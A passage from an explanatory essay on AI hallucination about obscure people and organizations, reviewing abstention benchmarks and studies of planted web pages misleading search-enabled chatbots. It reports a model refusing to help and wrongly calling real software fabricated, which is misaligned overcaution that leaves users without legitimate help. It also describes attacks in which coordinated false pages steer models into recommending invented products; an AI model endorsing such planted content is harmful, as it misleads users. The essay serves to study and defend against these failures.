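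By contrast, tests about real subjects find that larger models hallucinate less. In *KGHaluBench*, which asks about entities drawn at random from Wikidata, models with 8 to 32 billion parameters gave a description that didn't fit the entity in about 55% of the answers they attempted, compared with 12% for the large commercial models. Larger models probably do better on these tests because they contain more information about real subjects, which doesn't help with a question that has no answer. The extra information would therefore help Fenwick only if some of it were about her.

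The evidence on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, is less consistent. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models declined 24% less often on average than versions of the same models without reasoning training. Giving them more room to reason usually made them decline even less often. Sometimes the intermediate steps expressed doubt but the final answer was definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models recognized internally that a problem had no solution but failed to decline.

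Kirichenko and colleagues also tested a version of Llama after successive stages of training. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct, made the model decline to answer fewer questions. This is consistent with the argument by Kalai and colleagues that rewarding correct answers teaches models to guess. Unlike the comparison of finished chatbots, this test compares the same model before and after such training, but it covers only one small model.

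Later results suggest that reasoning does not always have this effect. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 declined considerably more often with reasoning switched on, especially on questions about little-known subjects. DeepSeek's models showed the opposite pattern. The difference probably comes from what each company rewarded during training.

In PhantomBench, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B also hallucinated less when it reasoned for longer. Its hallucination rate on questions about where an invented term came from fell from 73% at the low reasoning setting to 44% at the medium one. However, at the medium setting the model finished only a quarter of those answers before it reached the length limit, and Jung and Gonen scored only finished answers. If the unfinished answers were to harder questions, excluding them could account for much of the improvement.

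### False claims inside a refusal

A model can decline to answer and still state something false. Jung and Gonen read 64 answers counted as refusals and found that 23 made specific claims about related subjects. Eleven of those 23, or 17% of the 64, contained a false claim.

In one example, Qwen 3 8B was asked about the "Delta Air train crash", which never happened. It correctly replied that there seemed to be no well-documented event of that name, but then invented a 2017 incident in which a train derailment near Atlanta's airport briefly grounded a Delta plane. Researchers counting abstentions would score this answer as a success.

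A sample of 64 is too small for a precise rate, but the pattern is a problem for obscure people. A chatbot might tell the donor that it has no information about Orla Fenwick of the Saltmarsh Reading Fund, then mention a different Fenwick who left a charity after a dispute. The donor may later remember the dispute but not that the chatbot had no information about Orla Fenwick.

A model can also switch subjects without mentioning it. A model asked about the nonexistent "death-inducing excitation" might describe the death-inducing signaling complex, which is real. Jung and Gonen point out that the user is likely to overlook the substitution. A model asked about Fenwick would be doing the same thing if it gave an accurate biography of the rower.

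### Can an invented name stand in for an obscure one?

PhantomBench's results would be more relevant to Fenwick if models treated real but rare things as they treat invented ones. Jung and Gonen tested this by asking eight models about rare things, with no more than 15 matches in Dolma, and common things, with at least 500. Across 64 combinations of model, kind of question and type of name (term or entity), the abstention rate for invented things had a correlation of 0.78 with the rate for rare things, but only 0.31 with the rate for common things.

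The models also declined in similar ways for invented and rare things. They might admit ignorance, suggest a similar name, ask for context or guess from the parts of the word. On a scale from 0 (an identical mix of these responses) to 1 (no overlap), the median distance between the mixes for invented and rare things was 0.09. The median distance from either mix to the one for common things was more than 0.4.

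This is good evidence that a model that often declines questions about invented things also tends to decline questions about rare ones. It doesn't mean that the model declines equally often in both cases, because a constant difference between two sets of numbers doesn't affect their correlation. Suppose three models decline 95%, 80% and 60% of questions about invented things, and 60%, 45% and 25% of questions about rare things. The correlation is a perfect 1, but anyone who used the first set of rates to predict the second would overestimate how often each model declines by 35 percentage points.

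The 64 pairs also come from only eight models, so they provide much less evidence than 64 separate tests would. Part of the correlation may exist because some kinds of question make models decline more, whatever the subject.

Fan and colleagues likewise found that, for art and research papers, models declined more often when an item was invented and hallucinated more often when it was real but little known. Most of HalluHard consists of long conversations, but they also wrote 350 short questions to see when models decline. In the art and research questions, they used the same templates for invented items and for real ones, which were works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. One question was about the dimensions of a real painting by Abir Karmakar, and another was about which gallery represented a work by an artist who doesn't exist.

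Their explanation is that an invented item has no consistent trace in the training text, whereas a little-known one usually has some. The model therefore has a chance of guessing right about the little-known item, which makes it more likely to answer. This is some evidence that a little exposure to a name can be worse than none, an idea Ferrando and colleagues didn't test.

Another possible explanation is that the invented names were easier to recognize as fake. HalluHard's inventions include "Mount Everbriar" and an artwork called "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", which both sound like fantasy fiction. In PhantomBench, models hallucinated somewhat more about invented names that looked more plausible, although the correlation was only about 0.2. Fan and colleagues also had just 50 questions in each group. Their result shows that success on invented names may not carry over to obscure ones,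 but the sample is too small to tell how large the difference is.

For now, PhantomBench is better for comparing models than for estimating how often a model would mislead someone about a real subject.

### Real, little-known people

PhantomBench contains no people. One of its sources was the PopQA question set, but because of privacy concerns, Jung and Gonen removed the entries they expected to refer to humans.

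Their method would also work badly for people. They treat absence from Dolma as a sign that something doesn't exist, on the reasonable assumption that real terms and events leave some written record. But many living people appear in no document that a web crawler has collected. A program that recombined first names and surnames would soon produce a real person's name, and the check might label that person, or Fenwick herself, as nonexistent.

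KGHaluBench does include people. Each question names an entity and asks for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular facts, such as a person's occupation, place of birth and children. Questions about people also give the years of birth and death to help the model identify the right person. But the test checks each answer against a Wikipedia description, and it skips any entity without figures for page views or other measures of popularity. Even its little-known people therefore have some coverage on Wikipedia, and it doesn't report results for them separately.

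Models are probably less accurate about people without a Wikipedia article. Fan and colleagues cite a 2024 study, *WildHallucinations*, in which models hallucinated more about entities that had no Wikipedia page. A good test for Fenwick's case would ask about real people who had given permission and had two or three reliable pages each. It would compare the answers with the pages and with what the people said was true. It would also include questions that no page could answer, to check whether the model declines to answer them.

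### The cost of caution

A model that declines too readily is also a problem, because users miss the little true information there is about an obscure person. KGHaluBench covers both problems by sorting answers into three groups: aligned answers, which resemble the entity's Wikipedia description; hallucinated answers, which do not; and refusals.

| Model | Aligned | Hallucinated | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
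| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 58.7% | 2.5% |

The two models described the right subject equally often, which KGHaluBench takes as a sign of equally broad knowledge. Llama declined about half of the remaining questions, while Gemma gave wrong answers to nearly all of them. Llama's refusals prevented many false descriptions without reducing the number of good ones.

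Even in their aligned answers, both models got about half of the requested facts wrong or left them out. The automatic sorting agreed with human judges 79% of the time.

Other models declined far more often. GPT-OSS 20B refused 56% of the questions, and GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 refused about half. The larger GPT-5 refused 10%. Based on the published rates, GPT-5-mini gave about 4 hallucinated descriptions and 46 suitable ones per 100 questions, while GPT-5 gave about 7 hallucinated descriptions and 83 suitable ones. Switching from GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini would therefore avoid about 3 hallucinated descriptions per 100 questions but lose more than 35 suitable ones.

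Not all of those refusals were necessarily mistakes, because the smaller model may have known less. To find out, researchers would have to make it answer the questions it refused and count how many it got right.

Users need selective abstention, where a model declines the questions it would get wrong and answers those it would get right. PhantomBench measures this roughly by comparing how often models refuse questions about invented things and about common ones. Most models declined more often when the things were invented. But the three that were best at this, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to refuse more questions about common things. Some of their apparent awareness of their limits may therefore be a general reluctance to answer.

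### Reading the rates together

Researchers use "hallucination rate" for several different fractions, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose three models each answer 100 questions about obscure charities.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Wrong | 40 | 15 | 5 |
| Declined | 10 | 40 | 90 |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 44% | 25% | 50% |
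| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 80% | 27% | 5% |
| Right minus wrong | 10 | 30 | 0 |

Model A has the highest accuracy. Model C has the fewest wrong answers and by far the lowest rate in the fifth row, but it answers very few questions correctly, and half of its answers are false. Model B scores highest if a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds. If a wrong answer subtracts three times as much, B scores zero, the same as a model that declines every question.

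The table also suggests that B declines selectively rather than indiscriminately. B declined 30 more questions than A, and had 5 fewer right answers and 25 fewer wrong ones. Withdrawing 30 of A's answers at random would have removed about 17 right answers and 13 wrong ones. B's extra refusals therefore fell mostly on questions that A got wrong.

### Results for the newest models

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has a test that reports accuracy as well as hallucination. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining to answer scores zero. In October 2026 the company replaced the test with a harder version of 3,000 questions.

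Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right (fifth row of the table above). A rate of 90% therefore means that the model answered 90% of those questions wrongly and declined or partly answered the rest, not that 90% of all its answers were false.

By this measure the best recent models are very cautious. Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 11%. Carbon also had the highest net score, 54. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a lower net score of 46.

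These figures imply that, out of 100 questions, Fable 5.1 got 68 right and about 22 wrong, for a net score of 46, and declined or partly answered only about 10. Its hallucination rate was therefore close to 70%. Carbon got about 59 right and 5 wrong, and declined or partly answered the rest. Someone who can check every answer might prefer Fable 5.1 because it gets more right. The donor, who can't easily check, would be safer with Carbon.

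Argon had a lower hallucination rate, but its net score was outside the top three, so it can't have answered more than about 48 of 100 questions correctly. It must have declined or only partly answered about half or more of them.

But developers can reduce hallucination without giving up accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy rose by four points. These figures come from the older set of questions and aren't comparable with the October results, but they show that OpenAI found a way to make the model decline more selectively. When Astra didn't have the right answer, it still gave a wrong one about half the time.

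The company's overall ranking of models now gives some credit for not guessing. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test counts for 10% of a model's total score and avoiding hallucinations counts for 5%. This differs from the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticized, but a developer still gains more from an extra point for accuracy than from an extra point for avoiding hallucinations.

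The test provides little evidence of how models answer questions about people like Fenwick, because its questions come from authoritative academic and industry sources, so at least one reliable document supports each answer. If models are most likely to guess about half-familiar names, as Fan and colleagues suggest, a model could do well on this test and still invent a career for a charity director.

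Developers also publish their own hallucination rates, which can look far lower. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that the rate had dropped to 2% within a few hours, while the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol had dropped from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its "best estimate of available model performance", and it later changed the rate again.

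OpenAI's 2% and Artificial Analysis' 51% can both be right, because they come from different tests and the choice of fraction alone can produce a gap of that size. A model that gets 96 of 100 questions right, gets 2 wrong and declines 2 has an error rate of 2% across all the questions, but a hallucination rate of 50% by Artificial Analysis' definition. Any good model will have a low error rate on easy questions. The hallucination rate is closer to what the donor needs to know, because she is asking about someone the model has probably never learned about.

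## Does web search correct the gap or expose it to planted pages?

A model that learned nothing about Fenwick in training can still look her up on the web. The search helps the donor if it returns the charity's staff page, but not if it returns only the planted accusation.

### What search adds for rare subjects

The best early evidence for search comes from *When Not to Trust Language Models*, in which researchers gave ten models one Wikipedia paragraph with each PopQA question. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 2.7 billion parameters that was given the paragraph beat the much larger GPT-3 without one. The gains were largest for obscure subjects. The paragraph added little on popular subjects, where the models could already answer correctly, and sometimes led them to a wrong answer.

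The table shows what happened when GPT-3 received a paragraph chosen by the better of the two search methods.

| GPT-3's answers | Share of questions | How often the paragraph contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without the paragraph | 24% | 83% |
| Wrong without it, right with it | 17% | 88% |
| Right without it, wrong with it | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong with and without it | 49% | 11% |

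Search corrected 17% of the answers but made 10% wrong that had been right, for a net gain of seven points. Most of the remaining errors occurred when the search returned a paragraph that didn't contain the answer. Accuracy rose further, to 46.5%, when the researchers used search only for subjects whose popularity fell below a threshold. Under that rule, a model would look up Fenwick but answer questions about Dante from memory.

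This was a favorable test, because every subject had a Wikipedia article and nobody had planted anything. *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) used names that people had typed into a chatbot, and 52% of them had no Wikipedia page. The researchers asked 15 models, four of which could search the web, for a paragraph about each of 7,917 names. When they switched search off, three of the four made more errors and one made fewer, but the differences were small.

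Search also seemed to make models attempt more questions. Llama 3 70B attempted 88% of them, while Sonar-Large, a web-searching model built on it, attempted 98%. Zhao and colleagues dropped any name for which they found no usable web page, so these results don't cover the names with the least information online.

Newer models gain much more from search. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, compared with 49% from memory in the test by Kalai and colleagues. On HalluHard's own questions, which are harder, web search cut the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims that were hallucinated from about 60% to about 30%.

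Many of the remaining claims in that 30% cited a suitable source for details it didn't contain. For example, a chatbot could link to Fenwick's staff page beside a sentence about a degree the page doesn't list, and the donor would have to open the link to notice.

Search helps with checking claims as well as answering questions. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), search results made five Qwen 3 models better at finding and correcting hallucinations. The weaker models gained most, but even with search they could trail the best models without it. The benefit depended on the quality of the pages and how well the model could filter them.

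Rare names make that filtering harder. *Think Before You Link* (2026) tested models on entity linking, which means matching a name in a text to the right entry in a reference source, here Wikipedia. Models without reasoning training ran three to five searches per name, while reasoning models ran one or two. The right entry appeared more often in the search results of the models without reasoning training, but the reasoning models chose it more often. On rare entities, a reasoning model beat a larger model without such training by 5–7%, although the two were nearly equal overall. A model that looks up Orla Fenwick has to do the same kind of matching when the results include both the rower and the charity director.

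### When search finds nothing useful

If nobody has written about a subject, an empty search could prompt the model to say so. Before publishing any of the pages in their experiment, Guerra and colleagues asked ChatGPT about 23 of their invented subjects. In 17 cases it replied that it could find no such thing. In the other six it related the invention to something real, and three of those answers also contained unsupported claims. ChatGPT probably did better here than it would on a random set of inventions, because the researchers had kept only subjects for which it had already reported finding little or nothing.

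Other evidence suggests that search makes models less likely to decline to answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable because they asked about the future, assumed something false or left out a necessary detail. With search, accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while the share of unanswerable questions that the models declined fell from about 54% to 48%. But much of that fall came from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, whose share fell by 33 points. The other eight models' shares fell by an average of about 2.5 points.

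How often the models declined to answer depended heavily on what the search returned. They declined 89–99% of the time when every relevant document suggested that the question had no answer, but only 16–20% of the time when every relevant document seemed to support one. Documents suggesting that there was no answer made up just 13–22% of the search results for unanswerable questions, because people seldom publish pages about what nobody knows. No web page explains that Fenwick's early career is undocumented, so a search for it will return loosely related pages about other people.

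When Xie and colleagues let OpenAI's o4-mini run up to 19 searches, its accuracy leveled off after about seven, but it kept declining fewer unanswerable questions as the number of searches grew. GPT-4o-mini also declined less often after a run of questions in the same conversation that it could answer. A donor who first asks about several large charities may therefore be less likely to get "I don't know" as an answer about Fenwick's.

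### Fifty-six invented subjects

The BBC reporter's hot-dog page showed that one planted page could change an answer when no other pages competed with it. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra and colleagues tested how often that happens by inventing 56 harmless subjects or claims across the five types of data void. These included the term "algorithmic sanctuary zones", meaning places where sensors and automated decisions are switched off, and a false claim about why small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were painted red.

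The researchers published one page about each invention. They then asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro a question about it in neutral, excited and skeptical versions. All 504 answers in the main analysis come from one day, 25 days after the pages went up.

Planted content or a link to it appeared in 156 answers, or 31%. Of these, 144 used the content and linked to the page, five used it without a link, and seven only listed the link.

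Whether a page appeared depended most on where the researchers had published it.

| Site | Inventions | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 20 | 78% | 38% | 52% | 56% |
| New, indexed by Google | 21 | 14% | 43% | 30% | 29% |
| New, left for search engines to discover | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 56 | 33% | 30% | 30% | 31% |

The pages in the third row never appeared in an answer. Without them, the overall rate is 42.3%, which is a better guide than the 31% to what happens once a page can be found. The 31% depends partly on how many pages the researchers put on each kind of site, and a page that nobody had found after 25 days might still turn up later.

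An established site differs from a new one in age, reputation and the number of sites that link to it, and the experiment can't separate these factors. Each invention also had a page on only one kind of site, so the rows compare different inventions as well as different sites.

An accusation on a long-standing local website is therefore a greater danger to Fenwick than the same text on a site created last week. But pages on new sites still appeared in 29% of answers when Google had indexed them.

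### The subject and the style of the page

False claims attached to a recent event succeeded most often. Adding up the published results for each invention gives success rates of 49% for breaking news, 33% for strategic new terms, 29% for outdated terms, 27% for fragmented concepts and 19% for problematic queries. After adjusting for the site and other factors, only breaking news and problematic queries clearly differed from the average.

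Golebiewski and boyd expected search engines to handle problematic queries better than breaking news, and these results are consistent with that. Guerra and colleagues suggest that search systems favor recent pages and that loaded questions make models more cautious, but they didn't test either explanation.

The results depended heavily on the particular invention. The page about green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi appeared in all nine answers to questions about it, while some other pages on the same established site never appeared. Differences between inventions accounted for about 37% of the variation that the measured factors left unexplained. Answers about the same invention therefore tended to be similar, so the study's 504 answers about 56 inventions provide less evidence than 504 independent answers would.

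Generative engine optimization made no detectable difference to whether the planted pages appeared. The researchers identified five features of writing and layout that were associated with retrieval or citation in ordinary ChatGPT searches, then included all five in 46 of the planted pages and none in the other ten. The results rule out a doubling of the odds of appearing, but ten pages are too few to detect a small effect. The lack of a difference makes sense if such features help a page mainly when it has rivals, because these pages had few or none.

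### Wording and warnings

Of the 149 answers that used planted content, 40 (26.8%) carried a warning. The researchers counted any hedge near the source, such as "not yet confirmed", as a warning.

Skeptical wording helped a little in two ways, and the last column of the table combines them.

| Wording of the question | Planted page appeared | Warnings, as a share of answers using the content | Content used without a warning, as a share of all answers |
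|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | 34% | 25% | 24% |
| Neutral | 31% | 16% | 25% |
| Skeptical | 28% | 41% | 15% |

The differences in the second column are small enough to be chance, but the effect on warnings is statistically clearer. Guerra and colleagues rightly conclude that users can't reliably prevent a planted page from appearing by asking skeptically, but doing so did reduce, from 25% to 15%, the share of answers that used planted content without a warning. The donor would do better to ask "Is there good evidence that this charity is under investigation?" than "Tell me about the investigation".

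Repeating the planted page's wording had the opposite effect. When the researchers added two phrases from the page to the neutral question, the page appeared in 39% of answers instead of 31%. Someone who copies the accusation's wording into a chatbot is therefore more likely to get the accusation back.

Answers also changed from day to day. Depending on the model, 82–86% of the inventions had the same outcome in the last two daily runs, but only 66–77% had the same outcome across all five days. Even if the donor gets a sound answer, another donor may see the accusation the next day.

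### Why the averages hide differences between models

Guerra and colleagues found no significant difference between the three models, whose totals were 33%, 30% and 30%. But the models differed more when the results were split by type of site. On the established site, the planted page appeared in 78% of Gemini's answers and 38% of ChatGPT's. On new sites that Google had indexed, it appeared in 14% of Gemini's answers and 43% of ChatGPT's.

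The statistical analysis couldn't detect this reversal. It used a logistic regression, which in simplified form is:

log-odds of appearing = baseline + effect of the site + effect of the model + other effects

The odds are the number of answers in which the page appeared divided by the number in which it didn't. The formula adds a single effect for each model, so the ratio it gives between Gemini's odds and ChatGPT's is the same on every kind of site. To let that ratio vary, the researchers would have needed an interaction term, an extra number for each combination of model and site.

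Averaging across the established and new sites hides large, opposite differences between Gemini and ChatGPT. On the established site, the page appeared in 47 of Gemini's 60 answers (odds of 47 to 13, or 3.6) and 23 of ChatGPT's 60 (odds of 0.62), so Gemini's odds were 5.8 times ChatGPT's. On the new sites, the counts were 9 of 63 for Gemini (odds of 0.17) and 27 of 63 for ChatGPT (odds of 0.75), so Gemini's odds were 0.22 times ChatGPT's. Averaged on the logarithmic scale that the regression uses, the two ratios come to about 1.1, which looks like almost no difference between the models.

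The researchers also ran a test that ruled out a large average difference between models. Because the test relied on the same formula, it did not rule out large differences on particular kinds of site.

The choice of inventions for each kind of site probably doesn't explain the reversal, since all the models were asked about the same inventions on each kind. But the 60 answers in each cell of the top row cover only 20 inventions, and nobody has yet formally tested the reversal. A likely explanation is that the products use different search systems, which rank the same page differently. Gemini searches with Google, but the researchers couldn't determine what ChatGPT uses.

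If that is the reason, the results depend more on which pages each system finds than on how critically each model reads them. Either way, the donor can't use the results to pick the safest chatbot, because she doesn't know in advance what kind of site a false page will be on.

### When planted pages compete with real ones

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found very large differences between models. Their test, SearchGEO, has 44 questions asking for advice on health, finance, law and consumer technology. All are about subjects with plenty of coverage, such as supplements for type 2 diabetes. The researchers saved real Google results and replaced one to three of the top ten with false pages promoting an invented product or service, without publishing anything on the live web.

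They counted an attack as successful only if the model's final answer recommended the invented product. A recommendation still counted if it came with general advice such as "consult your doctor", but merely mentioning the product did not count.

Each of 13 models faced six kinds of attack on every question. Three relied on hidden text or on a search summary that didn't match its page, and these hardly ever worked. The other three imitated good evidence, using either a single official-looking source, three sources that seemed independent, or three sources that cited one another.

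| Model | All six attacks | One official-looking source | Three seemingly independent sources | Three sources citing one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Average of all 13 | 13.4% | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% |

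The 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash is close to the 31% in the data-void experiment only by coincidence. The Gemini figure is an average over six kinds of attack, three of which usually failed and three of which often succeeded.

Even a failed attack could influence an answer. Chen and colleagues scored how far each answer had moved from a sound reference answer toward the attacker's claim. When three sources cited one another and the model still didn't recommend the product, the answer moved noticeably toward the claim in 15% of cases. The same happened in 8 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 264 answers across all six attacks.

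False pages succeeded more often when they appeared to come from more separate sources. With Gemini 3 Flash, one source succeeded 39% of the time, two 55% and three 77%. Repeating a single source two or three times made almost no difference, even though the copies also displaced real results. The position of the false pages among the ten results had no clear effect. The model seems to have responded to agreement between sources without checking whether they were independent.

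This result is worrying for obscure subjects, because even genuine pages about them often share one source, as two of the three pages about Fenwick do. But Chen and colleagues measured the effect of adding sources on only one model, Gemini 3 Flash, which was the most vulnerable in their test.

### Two defenses

The researchers tried two defenses on three of the more vulnerable models. The first was to instruct the model to rank sources by quality, look for two or three independent sources before accepting a claim, and treat web pages as possibly hostile. The second was to run the model inside OpenClaw, an open-source program that turns a language model into a personal assistant and comes with its own instructions and tools.

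| Model | No defense | Defensive instructions | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The instructions helped all three models, but not against every attack. When three sources cited one another, Gemini 3 Flash recommended the invented product slightly more often with the instructions (68%) than without them (66%). A rule requiring two or three independent sources may fail against this attack because the false pages appear to satisfy it. The same rule could make a model reject the true account of Fenwick's career, which has only one independent source.

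OpenClaw's effect depended on the model. Attacks with a single official-looking source became less successful against DeepSeek and MiniMax, but their success rate against Gemini rose from 27% to 59%. Chen and colleagues didn't identify which part of OpenClaw caused this.

They also had to tell the assistant to search, because by default it searched for only 29% of the questions when using Gemini and 0.3% when using MiniMax. An assistant that doesn't search can't repeat a planted page, but it must rely on stored knowledge.

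### Rejecting real things

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended an invented product in the main test. It often detected signs of coordination among the false pages and answered from the remaining results. A further test showed a drawback to discounting pages this way.

Chen and colleagues asked ten questions about which add-on to install in OpenClaw for tasks such as booking travel or running payroll. When the search results contained no false pages, Sonnet gave no useful answer to any of the ten. It rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fabricated or unsafe in eight cases, although both are real. GPT-5.4-mini gave a sensible answer every time.

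The two models' results reversed when three false pages promoted each of ten invented add-ons. Sonnet rejected all ten, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted them all and gave the command to install them. In a related test on three different assistants, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 of 18 invented add-ons, GPT-5.5 accepted 16 and Sonnet accepted none.

Sonnet's false rejections seem to depend on what is at stake. When the researchers changed the task in four of the OpenClaw scenarios to one that only involved reading information, such as summarizing flight prices, Sonnet stopped denying that the software was genuine, though it still usually gave no useful answer. It also made no false rejections in small tests on one of the other assistants and on ordinary programming tools, so the problem may be fairly specific to OpenClaw.

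For an obscure organization, a false rejection can do as much damage as a planted claim. If a chatbot tells the donor that the Saltmarsh Reading Fund appears to be fake, she will probably give her money to another charity.

GPT-5.4-mini almost never recommended an invented product in the main test, where it typically searched only once per question. Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied mostly on stored knowledge. That works for questions about password managers or diabetes, because the model has learned about established options. It would have learned much less about add-ons for a new program, and it accepted almost everything there. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, a good score on well-known subjects doesn't show that a model is safe to ask about Fenwick.

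### Appearance and endorsement

Guerra and colleagues found little overall difference between models, while Chen and colleagues concluded that the choice of model matters most. The findings are compatible because the two experiments measured different things.

| | Data-void experiment | SearchGEO |
|---|---|---|
| The question | About an invented subject or claim | For advice on a well-covered subject |
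| Competing pages | Few or none on the claim itself | At least seven real results |
| Does the search return the planted page? | Depends on a live search | Always, on the first search |
| What counts as success | Any use of the page or link to it, even with a warning | A recommendation of the invented product |
| Result | 31% overall | 0% to 31.4%, depending on the model |

A planted page can mislead someone only if the search returns it and the model then presents its claim as true. Guerra and colleagues measured whether pages appeared in answers. When a page was missing, their results don't show whether the search failed to return it or the model ignored it. Chen and colleagues guaranteed that the search returned the page and measured only how often the model presented its claim as true. Their percentages therefore overstate the risk from a page that search engines rarely return.

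The studies also resemble different questions the donor might ask. Asking "Which reading charities should I support?" is like the SearchGEO case, because a model can name many established charities and a fake one has to displace them. If the donor instead asks "Is the Saltmarsh Reading Fund under investigation?", the planted article may be the only page that addresses the question, which makes the situation closer to the data-void experiment.

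Gemini 3 Flash was tested in both studies, which allows a rough comparison. On the established site, planted pages appeared in 78% of its answers. Overall, about 18% of its answers that used planted content carried a warning. If that rate held on the established site, roughly 64% of its answers there used the content without a warning. In SearchGEO, where real pages competed, a single false source led the model to recommend the product 27–39% of the time.

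The gap is consistent with competing pages protecting the answer. But part of it comes from the scoring, because presenting a claim without a warning is an easier criterion to meet than recommending a product. Guerra and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison with well-covered subjects, so their results don't show how much more vulnerable data voids are.

They also didn't test any Claude model. Sonnet got a perfect score in SearchGEO partly by setting aside the suspicious pages and answering from the rest, which it couldn't do if the planted page were the only one.

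### An experiment that would settle it

A better test would vary only the number of accurate pages about a single subject. Guerra and colleagues point out that comparing obscure subjects with well-known ones is difficult because some subjects are easier to exploit than others. Researchers could avoid this problem by inventing a harmless subject, deciding what is true about it, and writing both the accurate and the false pages. If they kept all the pages inside a simulated search engine, nobody outside the study would see them.

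Each model would answer the same questions with zero, one, three or ten accurate pages and with zero, one or three false ones. The researchers would record which pages the search returned and score every answer for appearance and endorsement. They would also count how often the model declined to answer, and how often it rejected the subject as fake when only accurate pages were present. The analysis would need an interaction term between the model and the number of accurate pages. It would also need far more than 56 subjects, because the results varied so much from one invention to the next.

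A separate live test with harmless pages could measure how often each product's search system finds pages on different kinds of site.

If one accurate page sharply reduced endorsement in every model, that would support the third view, and Fenwick could protect herself considerably by getting one good article published. If some models rejected false pages even without an accurate page, and still accepted real but obscure subjects, that would strengthen the first view, because better judgment in the model would be enough. If three false pages outweighed three accurate ones, publishing additional reliable text would not be enough without a way to detect sources that only appear independent.

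## Who is harmed, and how often does it happen?

Guerra and colleagues found planted content in 31% of answers, but hardly anyone outside their study would ask a chatbot about algorithmic sanctuary zones. The number of people harmed in ordinary use depends on how often they ask about low-information entities, how often the answer is false or planted, and how often they act on it:

people misled into acting = questions asked × share about obscure subjects × share of those answered falsely × share of false answers acted on

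Nobody has good measurements of these three shares for ordinary chatbot use. The invented percentages below show how much that matters.

| | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| About an obscure subject | 1% | 20% |
| Answered falsely | 5% | 40% |
| Acted on | 2% | 20% |
| People misled into acting | 10 | 16,000 |

The high guesses are 8 to 20 times the low ones, but the result is 1,600 times as large.

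Using a share from another group of questions would also give a wrong total, because people ask for different reasons. Someone who asks about Dante is probably curious, while the donor who asks about Fenwick is deciding whether to give money, so she is more likely to act on what she reads.

### How often people ask

Many people look things up with AI. About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). In Britain, the consumer group Which? surveyed 4,189 adults in September 2025, and more than half said they used AI to search the web (Laughlin, *Can you trust AI?*). Information-seeking made up 24% of ChatGPT use in July 2025, up from 14% a year earlier, according to OpenAI figures cited in Seer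 Interactive's *How LLMs Amplify Brand Misconceptions & How to Address Them With GEO*.

None of these figures separates questions about famous people from questions about obscure ones. The best hint is Zhao and colleagues' finding that 52% of the names in their sample of chatbot conversations had no Wikipedia page. That percentage counts each name once, however many people typed it, so it doesn't measure the share of questions that were about such names.

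Elections can raise many obscure questions at once. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026) describes Mia Taylor, a Los Angeles County voter who faced dozens of local contests, photographed her ballot and asked Claude for help. Her story doesn't show how many people do this.

People also get AI answers without choosing to use a chatbot, because search engines put AI summaries above their results. When NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots on foreign propaganda claims in 2026, they also put the same questions to the largest search engines. They found that some AI summaries warranted more caution than the chatbots' answers.

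### Why test results are not everyday error rates

Researchers usually write questions that they expect models to struggle with. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but people who quote the results can leave out that context. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) describes NewsGuard's 35% as the rate at which chatbots return false claims to "news prompts". A reader could take this to mean that a third of ordinary questions about the news get a false answer.

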